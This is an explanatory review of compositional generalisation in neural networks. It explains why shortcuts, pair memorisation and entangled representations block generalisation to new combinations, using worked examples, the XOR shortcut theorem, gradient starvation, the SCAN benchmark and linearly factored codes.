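# Compositional and entangled feature learning in neural networks: why shortcuts block generalisation to new combinations

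## What it means to generalise to new combinations

Compositional generalisation, which many researchers call systematic generalisation, is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows the colour red and the shape of a circle recognises a red circle the first time they see one, and someone who has just learned a new verb can follow an instruction to perform the action twice. Since the 1980s, researchers have disputed whether artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots, can do the same.

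The dispute matters in practice because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the amount of data. Ten properties with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) charted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found most of the pairs missing. Even plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", are rare or absent.

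### Features, loss and factors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and produces an answer. The numbers that the intermediate layers compute are the network's internal representation of the input. A feature is any property of the input that these computations detect, such as redness, a corner or the word "twice".

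Training adjusts the network's weights using a training set, which pairs inputs with correct answers. The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and is zero for a perfect match. A procedure called gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the network's answers to the training examples, not on how the network arrived at them.

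A factor is a property of the input that can vary independently of the others, such as colour or shape. Each factor takes several values, and a combination is one choice of value for every factor, such as red and square. Experimenters test compositional generalisation by leaving some combinations out of training and then testing the network on them. They include every individual value somewhere in training, because no one could expect a network to handle a colour that was absent from its training data. Ordinary tests are much less demanding because they use new images of combinations that appeared in training.

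### Nine objects, three of them in training

Three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (square, circle, triangle) give nine combinations. The task is to name the shape. The training images show only red squares, blue circles and green triangles, in many sizes and positions. In a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns, these are the three cells on the diagonal.

Three simple predictors name the shape correctly for every training pair. A shape reader detects the outline and ignores colour. A colour reader maps red to "square", blue to "circle" and green to "triangle". A pair store holds the three whole objects with their names and looks up each new picture among them.

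| Object | In training | Shape reader | Colour reader | Pair store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | square | square | square |
| Blue circle | yes | circle | circle | circle |
| Green triangle | yes | triangle | triangle | triangle |
| Red circle | no | circle | square | no entry |
| Red triangle | no | triangle | square | no entry |
| Blue square | no | square | circle | no entry |
| Blue triangle | no | triangle | circle | no entry |
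| Green square | no | square | triangle | no entry |
| Green circle | no | circle | triangle | no entry |

The shape reader is right on all six held-out pairs. The colour reader gets all six wrong because it answers with the shape that went with each colour in training, which is never the shape in a held-out picture. Random guessing would get about two of the six right, so a score well below chance suggests that a network has learned a definite rule other than the intended one.

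The pair store has no answer for a new combination until someone adds a similarity rule. One natural rule counts shared factor values. A red circle shares its colour with the stored red square and its shape with the stored blue circle, so "square" and "circle" tie. If shape counts for slightly more than colour, the pair store gives the same answers as the shape reader on all six pairs, and if colour counts for more, it gives the colour reader's answers. Its answers on new combinations therefore depend on the similarity rule, which the three stored pairs do not determine.

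All three predictors have zero training loss if the loss counts wrong answers. (The smoother losses that engineers use in practice only approach zero, but all three predictors can get arbitrarily close to it.) *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes this in terms of the weights. Every setting of the weights that names colours correctly in all nine cells has zero loss on the diagonal, and so does every setting that names shapes correctly in all nine. No setting belongs to both kinds, and low loss on the diagonal alone gives no reason to prefer either.

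The same group ran the experiment with real networks and pictures of simple shapes. Colour, shape, size and orientation varied together in training, so any one of them was enough to give the answer. The researchers trained three different types of network, each from ten random starting points, then scored the answers on all combinations against each factor in turn, as if that factor had been the task. Every type showed a strong bias towards colour, with a score near 100 per cent. Two of the three types scored 33.3 per cent for shape, which is what a network that uses only colour gets for being right on the diagonal third of the grid. The third type, a convolutional network, was less extreme and picked up some of the other factors. The loss cannot explain such a consistent bias, so the cause must lie elsewhere in the networks or their training.

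Calling the colour reader "wrong" also depends on knowledge from outside the training set, because "square" is an arbitrary label to the network. If the experimenter had meant the labels to name colours, the same three training pairs would have worked, and the shape reader would have failed on all six new pairs.

If the training data include the right counterexample, low training loss can rule out a shortcut such as the colour code, but no training set of any size can rule out storage. Suppose training also includes one red circle, labelled "circle". The colour code now gives a wrong answer in training, so its loss rises above zero. The pair store gains a fourth entry. Even with eight of the nine cells in training, it fits them all but has no answer for the ninth. A network could also combine the two by keeping the colour code and storing the red circle as an exception. It would reach zero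 loss again and still fail on the remaining five pairs.

### Shortcuts, conjunction features and entangled representations

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not when the factors are recombined. In the example above, colour is a shortcut, although it is a clean single factor and would work well in a task about colour. The core feature, here shape, determines the correct answer for every combination. A conjunction feature responds only to one particular combination, such as "red square", so it carries no information about combinations left out of training.

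A formula from Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, shows the difference. They studied kernel models, which compute an answer from the similarity between a new input and each training input, and assumed that similarity depends only on how many factor values two inputs share. With two factors, the output on the training pairs takes the form

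f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape).

Naming three shapes takes one such output per name. The last term, f₁₂, can have a separate value for every training pair, so it can fit any training set. For a pair outside training, it contributes nothing and the output is f₁ + f₂. The colour reader consists of only f₁, the shape reader of only f₂ and the pair store of only f₁₂. Mixtures of these are common. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that models partly memorise their training pairs even when they have extracted the correct rule.

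Conjunction features can be useful when a task contains exceptions. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) analyses a model that learns which of two items ranks higher, where a few pairs go against the general order. If the model only adds up a value per item, it extends the order to new pairs but cannot learn the exceptions. If it relies only on conjunctions, it memorises but does not generalise.

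In an entangled internal representation, changing one factor changes how the network represents another. Suppose a network encodes four objects with two numbers each: red square (0, 0), red circle (1, 0), blue square (1, 1), blue circle (0, 1). The four codes all differ, so the network has lost no information. But changing a square to a circle raises the first number for red objects and lowers it for blue ones. If a later layer learns from red objects that a first number of 1 means "circle", it will misclassify the shape of every blue object. A factored representation has a separate part for each factor, so the first number would represent shape for every colour.

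Much of the current vocabulary for this contrast comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Lehman and Stanley (2026) add, in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, that training loss doesn't determine the form of the representation, just as it doesn't determine the choice between colour and shape. They illustrate this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens and closes the skull's mouth, while changing a weight in the other network tends to distort the picture incoherently. The researchers chose the Picbreeder weight for its effect, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure it. It does show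 that very different internal representations can produce the same output.

These properties can occur separately. A network with a perfectly factored code may still answer by colour, because its final layer can use either factor. Nor does an entangled code require the network to use a shortcut. Conjunction features and entanglement are more closely related. If a network has one unit for each pair of colour and shape, changing the colour always changes which unit represents "circle", which is the most extreme form of entanglement.

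### Where the debate came from

The worry about storing whole combinations is the older one. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then known as connectionist models, were the wrong kind of theory for the human mind. Their evidence was systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. For example, nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". A person who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book could have such gaps, since one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts that recur from one to the next, which they believed connectionist models lacked.

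The phrase book is a pair store, and the paper also contains an early objection to conjunction features. Some connectionists had proposed features that combine a person with a role, such as "John as the one who loves". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this feature is no more related to "John as the one who is loved" than to "has a handle", so there is no reason to expect a system that can express the first to be able to express the second. They accepted that idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

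Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument was about explanation more than behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences, formed from two names and one relation. A mind could store the four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three. Later experiments measure compositional generalisation by behaviour, so success in them does not by itself answer the 1988 challenge.

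In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni turned the thought experiment into a benchmark called SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial English of 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, translates into a left turn followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and were then the standard tool for such tasks. After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best configuration got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on a random 4 per cent was enough to reach about 93 per cent accuracy.

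They then held out every combination containing "jump", so the networks learned it only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in commands of every form. On composed commands such as "jump twice", the best configuration for this test scored 1.2 per cent, and the one that had done best across all the experiments scored 0.08 per cent. The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent. Lake and Baroni attributed the gap to the training outputs, where the left-turn action also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", but the jump action occurred only in the answer to "jump" itself.

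The networks may have failed because nothing in training indicated that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni tested this by adding composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3 per cent with eight added commands, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner with a general rule for "twice" should not need so many. In the original network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" was far from those of all other commands. The failure therefore looks more like the result of storing "jump" as an isolated entry than of learning a shortcut.

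In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), the same two researchers, Lake and Baroni, brought errors on the "jump" test below 1 per cent by training a standard transformer, the architecture of today's language models, on a stream of small tasks that require recombination. The change of architecture alone does not explain the improvement, because small transformers with ordinary training on the same commands still scored zero in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026). *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) had already argued that the SCAN benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

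Research on shortcuts developed separately, mostly on images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought it together and gave the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. Its examples come from the networks of the 2010s. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital that had taken them, and did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and when these changed, its accuracy fell to chance. They remarked that no network could have inferred from those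 training pictures that shape was the intended criterion.

The definition used here is narrower: a shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the answer once the factors are recombined. By the 2020 definition, a pair store also follows a shortcut, because it does well on new pictures of old combinations and badly on new combinations. The narrower definition is useful because it separates two failures that need different remedies. A counterexample in the training data pushes the colour reader to change, but not the pair store.

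### Three views and four questions

There are three views on what decides which kind of solution a network learns. One is that training favours the easiest predictive feature, so a network relies on colour whenever colour predicts the label and is easier to learn than shape. Another is that composition depends on factored representations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues for a strict version, in which the representation of a combination must be a sum of one vector per factor value. The third is that ordinary networks compose when they are large enough and training covers enough combinations. The coverage condition in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) excludes training sets like the diagonal, where red and square occur only with each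 other.

The views overlap but differ on four questions. The first is whether giving a network colour and shape as separate inputs is enough for it to generalise, or whether it can still store pairs and follow shortcuts. The second is whether a network that answers by colour never learned shape, or represents shape internally but does not use it. The third is how to interpret success in language models. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* that high scores can come from fitting new symbols into familiar structures, without any grasp of the rules. The fourth is whether removing a shortcut restores generalisation. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of their training sets of simple shapes, the networks relied on size instead.

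## The view that training favours the easiest predictive feature

A network could fit the nine-object training set equally well using colour or shape, yet the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained on such data relied on colour almost every time. One explanation is that gradient descent first strengthens the predictive feature that is easiest to detect, and that once the network predicts correctly from this feature, no error remains from which it could learn the others.

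### How one feature starves another

Take a network that sorts inputs into two classes by producing a number f, positive for one class and negative for the other. Write the correct label as y = +1 or y = −1. The product yf is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss for such tasks is log(1 + e^(−yf)), the two-class form of what engineers call cross-entropy. In a gradient descent step, each training example pulls on the weights with a strength of

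1 / (1 + e^(yf)).

At the start of training, f is close to zero and the strength is 0.5. At a margin of 5, the strength is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. It depends only on the margin, not on which feature produced it. So once colour has brought every training example to a margin of 5, the examples hardly change the weights that could detect shape, although shape predicts the label just as well.

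*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a fuller theory in *Gradient Starvation*. They studied very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of the weights, and gave each feature a strength that reflects how quickly the network can learn it. They proved that when two features of unequal strength occur together in the training examples, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one, even though the weaker one is unchanged.

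In a small demonstration, the same group trained a network on points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents, one per class. No straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

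Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment in which a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Learning to follow the arrows is a problem only because it lets the network predict every move, which leaves no error from which to learn chess.

Their image test used handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label in 90 per cent of one part of the training data and 80 per cent of the other. In the test data it matched in only 10 per cent. A normally trained network got 23.7 per cent of the test right, against 73.0 per cent for one trained on grey digits. They then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margins from growing,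 so every example continues to influence training. With the same training data, test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent. This network had learned the digits, but it had also learned colour, since it scored 9.4 per cent when given only colour, the same as the normally trained network.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the penalty acts directly on the vanishing error, although the researchers note that they chose its strength with access to the test data. The result is weaker evidence that networks prefer *easy* features. A quarter of the labels in this benchmark are deliberately wrong, so digit shape predicts at most 75 per cent of the training labels, while colour predicts about 85 per cent. Any method that selected the single most accurate feature would also have picked colour.

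### When the easy feature is the less accurate one

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) removed that ambiguity. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions. Until then, researchers had mostly cited it as a good thing, because it could explain why networks with far more weights than training examples don't overfit.

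The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it takes four. They trained networks on data with one single-cut feature and many five-band features, each sufficient to predict the label. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones, even 249 of them, had no effect.

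A version with images placed a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four common image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another variant, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while each of the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and were about 95 per cent accurate on the test data. The bias can therefore favour a simple feature over more predictive ones, which reduces accuracy even on ordinary test data without new combinations of features.

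Counting cuts works for artificial data, but nobody can count the cuts that "shape" requires in a photograph. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) proposed two more general terms in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. The predictivity of a feature is how often it indicates the right label in training. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built data with two hidden features, a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that. They made a feature more available by amplifying it, so that it made up a larger part of the input, or less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear transformation.

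Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. The group therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's. When the features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive, and this effect was stronger in deeper networks.

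Linear models, which only compute weighted sums, showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it. The group tried two kinds, of which the more common is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its weighted sum if this is positive and zero otherwise. They also proved a version of the result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the linear case, availability has no effect on how sensitive the network is to each feature. In the ReLU case, the more influential feature is the one with the larger product

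availability × separation,

where separation is half the distance between the centres of the two classes along that feature, and rises with predictivity. In their data, a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a separation of 1.28, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has 0.52. By this formula the worse feature dominates once it is about two and a half times as large in the input. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference only appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it establishes the direction of the bias better than its size.

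The same pattern appeared in images. When a circle and a square each had a colour that predicted the label, a standard image network favoured whichever object covered more pixels. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds whose background did not match their type.

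For natural images, though, "availability" is partly a name for whatever predictivity doesn't explain. Availability and predictivity are also hard to measure separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose as the shortcut's correlation with the correct label rose. The amplification experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set availability in advance.

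Hermann's linear models complicate the claim that gradient descent itself selects shortcuts, since they also learned by gradient descent. The type of unit also matters. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, build on findings that the bias comes from ReLU units. They used training to design other units that favoured more complex functions. Networks with these units did better on several kinds of task, including some with shortcuts.

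### A theorem about XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give the most complete proof that a network learns a shortcut first, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Earlier proofs mostly simplified the network or the training procedure. They analyse an ordinary two-layer ReLU network from its random starting weights to its final predictions, with both layers learning at once.

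Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they are equal. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals y in most training examples and −y in the rest. The remaining d − 3 numbers are random noise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label y | x₃ in the majority group | x₃ in the minority group |
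|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, because each value of either one occurs equally often with both labels, but together they determine it. The shortcut needs only x₃, and copying it gives the right label for every example in the majority group and the wrong label for every example in the minority group.

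The parameter λ is the minority group's share of the training data, so a smaller λ means a stronger correlation. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is useless. The setting is a small version of the grid of colours and shapes, with "equal or different" as the core feature and x₃ as the shortcut. Two of the four combinations are common. The other two are rare and form the minority group, each with a share of λ/2. If λ were zero, only the diagonal of the grid would remain.

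Training goes through three phases. In the first, the outputs are close to zero, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. The average of y times x₃ over the data is 1 − 2λ, which gives a steady gradient on the weights for x₃. The corresponding averages for x₁ and x₂ are zero. A neuron (one unit of the hidden layer) therefore moves towards XOR only as far as its random starting weights happen to favour the right combination of x₁ and x₂, and that tendency is tiny when the input is long.

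In the first, very short phase, each neuron's weight for x₃ takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output, so its response to x₃ pushes the answer in the right direction for the majority. In the second phase, the weight for x₃ grows exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow by a percentage per step, but the shortcut gains an additional amount at each step that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is x₃ for nearly all inputs.

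The third phase takes up most of the training. Since the network now copies x₃, its margin is about +γ on majority examples and −γ on minority examples, for some positive number γ. The weight for x₃ then changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) − λ / (1 + e^(−γ)).

The first term is the upward pull on the shortcut from the majority examples, which are numerous but already classified correctly. The second is the downward pull from the minority examples, which are misclassified but few. If λ is small enough, the first term stays larger and the shortcut keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Meanwhile, the majority's pull towards XOR shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−γ), and the minority is too small to make up for the loss. This is gradient starvation again, this time in a proof about a network that is not linear in its weights.

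The theorem covers a training run whose number of steps is at most proportional to log(d)/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step and has to shrink as d grows. At the end of this run, accuracy on the majority group tends to 1 and accuracy on the minority group tends to 0 as d grows. The network has then seen at least as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if x₃ were uninformative. The difficulty of XOR alone therefore can't explain the failure. Nor can the form of the input, since x₁, x₂ and x₃ arrive as separate, clean numbers. (Lippl and Stachenfeld also report a shortcut in kernel models with cleanly separated inputs.)

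LaBonte and Muthukumar acknowledge limits to their result. They study a two-layer network with binary inputs, one core feature and one shortcut, whereas real data may contain many of each. The theorem also requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data approaches zero as the input length d grows. The number of minority examples can still increase, because the required amount of data grows faster than d. A network can therefore be trained on a growing number of counterexamples and still get them wrong. However, the theorem describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

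Noise in training may also affect whether a network favours shortcuts. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes from a mathematical model of training that steps on the full data favour shortcuts, while steps on small batches favour core features. This seems to contradict the XOR theorem about SGD, but the two results may well be compatible, because the theorem's proof uses batches large enough to average out nearly all the noise.

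### When the rare combinations are not so rare

If λ stays constant as d grows, the weight for x₃ can't keep increasing. The two terms of the growth formula balance when

γ = log((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 2.2 for λ = 0.1. At this point the majority examples are many and slightly wrong, the minority examples are few and very wrong, and the two groups pull equally hard. On the shortcut they pull in opposite directions and cancel out. But XOR gives the right answer for both groups, so there the two pulls add up, and the XOR weights keep growing.

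LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this in an idealised single neuron. The weights for XOR, the core feature, grow exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ and eventually overtake those for the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 with 10 per cent minority examples and about 0.09 with 1 per cent. In this model the shortcut only delays the core feature, and the delay gets longer as minority examples get rarer.

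Their simulations with ten neurons and inputs of length 100 behaved the same way. For large enough λ, the shortcut weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network split into one group of neurons for XOR and another for x₃, and the x₃ group remained even when the XOR group was large. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because there is still no proof of the full dynamics with many neurons.

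Older experiments suggest the same. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on harder versions of XOR, where the label depends on the product of up to about ten inputs (the core feature) and the shortcut on the product of fewer. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, though even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. Given an endless supply of new examples, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99 per cent of them. When the training set was limited, the slow learning of the core feature led to worse final performance.

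Qiu and colleagues also found a case where the network learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, rather than the shortcut first. This happened with functions that a network can learn in stages, from easy parts to hard ones. They consider these functions closer to real data.

### Simplicity can also favour the rule

A bias towards simplicity can lead networks to shortcuts, but it can also favour composition, because one rule is shorter than a long list of cases. In *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) show that, among codes that give every object its own label, the compositional ones, which use one symbol per factor value, have the shortest descriptions.

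Nine objects in three colours and three shapes can receive nine distinct labels in 362,880 ways, but only 72 of these use one symbol for colour and one for shape. Specifying one of the 72 takes about 6 bits, compared with about 18 for one of the 362,880. With ten colours and ten shapes, the figures are about 45 bits and 525 bits. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) gives a general proof for any number of factors and values from two upwards. Redhardt and colleagues prove a similar result for network size, that the number of neurons needed for a compositional task grows at most linearly with the number of its parts.

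Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes an experiment on the separate question of whether gradient descent finds the short codes. It uses four objects (blue box, blue circle, red box, red circle) and labels of two binary digits, which allows 256 different codes. Eight are compositional, with one digit for colour and the other for shape. Sixteen give each object its own label but don't use separate digits for colour and shape. The remaining 232 give at least two objects the same label. The same network learned each code in turn, starting from the same weights each time.

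The network learned the compositional codes faster than the sixteen unsystematic ones, and across all 256 codes the correlation between description length and learning time was about 0.65. The explanation is again that training on one example changes weights that other examples share. When the network learns that the blue box has the label 00, it also becomes more likely to give other blue objects a first digit of 0 and other boxes a second digit of 0. These side effects are correct in a compositional code, but some of them are wrong in an unsystematic code, and later steps have to undo them.

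The experiment did not test new combinations, because all four objects were in the training set. It measured only the speed of learning. The effect also depended on the network and the optimiser. For a more realistic image network trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the correlation was reversed, at −0.51. The fastest codes to learn were those that gave every object the same label. The thesis argues that training accuracy excludes such codes when the task requires telling the objects apart. This is true, but many tasks don't require it. A network trained to name the shape can ignore the colour or, if it is trained only on the diagonal of the grid, the shape.

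The two arguments about simplicity concern different things. A *feature* is simple if a network can easily detect it in the input, whereas a *mapping* is simple if it has a short description once the features are available. In the nine-object example, the colour code and the correct rule are equally simple mappings, because the first is a list of three entries, one per colour, and the second is a list of three, one per shape. They differ in how hard it is to get from pixels to colour or to shape, a step that the description lengths above leave out. A pair store needs one entry per object, which is three for the diagonal and nine for the whole grid. A bias towards short mappings therefore works against a pair store as training covers more combinations, but it doesn't favour shape over colour.

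Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put both kinds of cost into one formula. They suppose that a network behaves like an ideal compressor of its training labels, which chooses the predictor p with the smallest total of

(bits to describe p) + N × (extra bits per example because p is imperfect),

where N is the number of training examples. The description of p covers everything from input to answer, so a feature that is hard to extract makes it longer. A shortcut has a small first term and a larger second one. The core feature wins once N is large enough for the saving per example to pay for the longer description.

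Suppose the core feature is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut. If the shortcut fails on 10 per cent of examples, it needs about 0.47 extra bits per example and loses its advantage after roughly 2,100 examples. If it fails on 1 per cent, this happens after about 12,400. In experiments with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. According to the theory, a very large training set can also make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues specific to that data, such as a set of watermarks that identify where an image came from, and the network then moves away from the core feature again.

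If colour predicts the label in every training example, the shape rule predicts no better. On this view, adding more red squares, blue circles and green triangles will therefore not make training favour the shape rule.

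## The view that composition depends on factored representations

The ease of learning some features may explain which properties a network relies on, but many researchers believe that how the network represents those properties determines whether it can handle new combinations. If it represents colour and shape separately, a later layer that has learned to recognise circles from red examples should also recognise blue circles.

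Bengio, Courville and Vincent made this a goal for the field in a 2013 review of representation learning. They argued that a good representation should disentangle the factors that vary in the data. The best-known attempt to achieve this was the beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2017. It builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Training minimises

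reconstruction error + β × (penalty on the code),

where the penalty grows as the codes depart from a standard distribution in which the numbers are independent of each other. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β pushes the numbers harder towards independence, in the hope that one will come to represent position, another size, and so on.

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recovering the independent factors behind unlabelled images without further assumptions, because different sets of factors can produce the same images. A little supervision, such as pairs of images that share some factors, can be enough. The argument that disentangled codes help generalisation remained mostly informal. Uselis and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that later tests of whether these codes help with new combinations gave mixed results. Their two papers replace the informal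 argument with theorems about one kind of factored code.

### Codes that add up

A representation is linearly factored if the code for every combination is a sum of one vector per factor value. For a combination c = (c₁, …, c_k) of k factors, this means

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k),

where z(c) is the code and uᵢ(cᵢ) is the vector for the value cᵢ of factor i. In terms of the earlier formula for kernel models, such a code has no conjunction term.

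Suppose a network uses the vectors (1, 1) for red, (0, 3) for blue, (0, 0) for square and (2, 1) for circle. The table compares the resulting codes with the entangled example from the introduction.

| Object | Linearly factored code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Red circle | (3, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |

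In the factored code, the first three objects determine the fourth:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square = (0, 3) + (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 4).

Subtracting the red square removes "red" and "square" from the sum, which leaves "blue" and "circle". The same calculation with the entangled code gives (2, 1), but the actual code for the blue circle is (0, 1).

In the factored code, shape and colour each correspond to a direction rather than to a single number. Changing a square to a circle always adds (2, 1), whatever the colour, and changing red to blue always adds (−1, 2), whatever the shape. A later layer can compute the shape by doubling the first number and adding the second, which gives 3 for both squares and 8 for both circles. In the entangled code, no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the squares from the circles.

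### Two combinations per value

If a representation is linearly factored, a few combinations can determine the codes for all the others. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues proved that, for two factors with n values each, two training combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that identifies both factors correctly in every combination. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000.

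The proof treats the vectors as unknowns and each training combination as an equation, such as

u(red) + u(square) = average code of the red squares.

The diagonal of the nine-object grid gives only three equations for six unknown vectors. If training also includes red circles, blue triangles and green squares, there are six equations, and each missing code can be computed from three known ones. For example, the code for a red triangle is the code for a red circle, minus the code for a blue circle, plus the code for a blue triangle.

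One of the six equations is redundant, because the three diagonal ones add up to the same total as the other three. The published proof counts all six equations as independent, but this doesn't affect its conclusion. The redundancy means that the equations fix the vectors only up to a shift, which is harmless because adding the same vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves every sum unchanged.

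The theorem assumes that the code is exactly factored and that the 2n vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, which lets a classifier separate colour from shape. It also assumes that the training data are balanced and that the training combinations form a closed chain: red square, red circle, blue circle, blue triangle, green triangle, green square and back to red square. Without a chain, it would not be enough for each value to occur in two combinations. With four colours and four shapes, for example, two colours could occur only with two of the shapes, and the other two colours only with the other two shapes. Each value would still occur in two combinations, but no equation would connect the two groups, so the codes for combining a colour from one group with a shape from the other would remain unknown.

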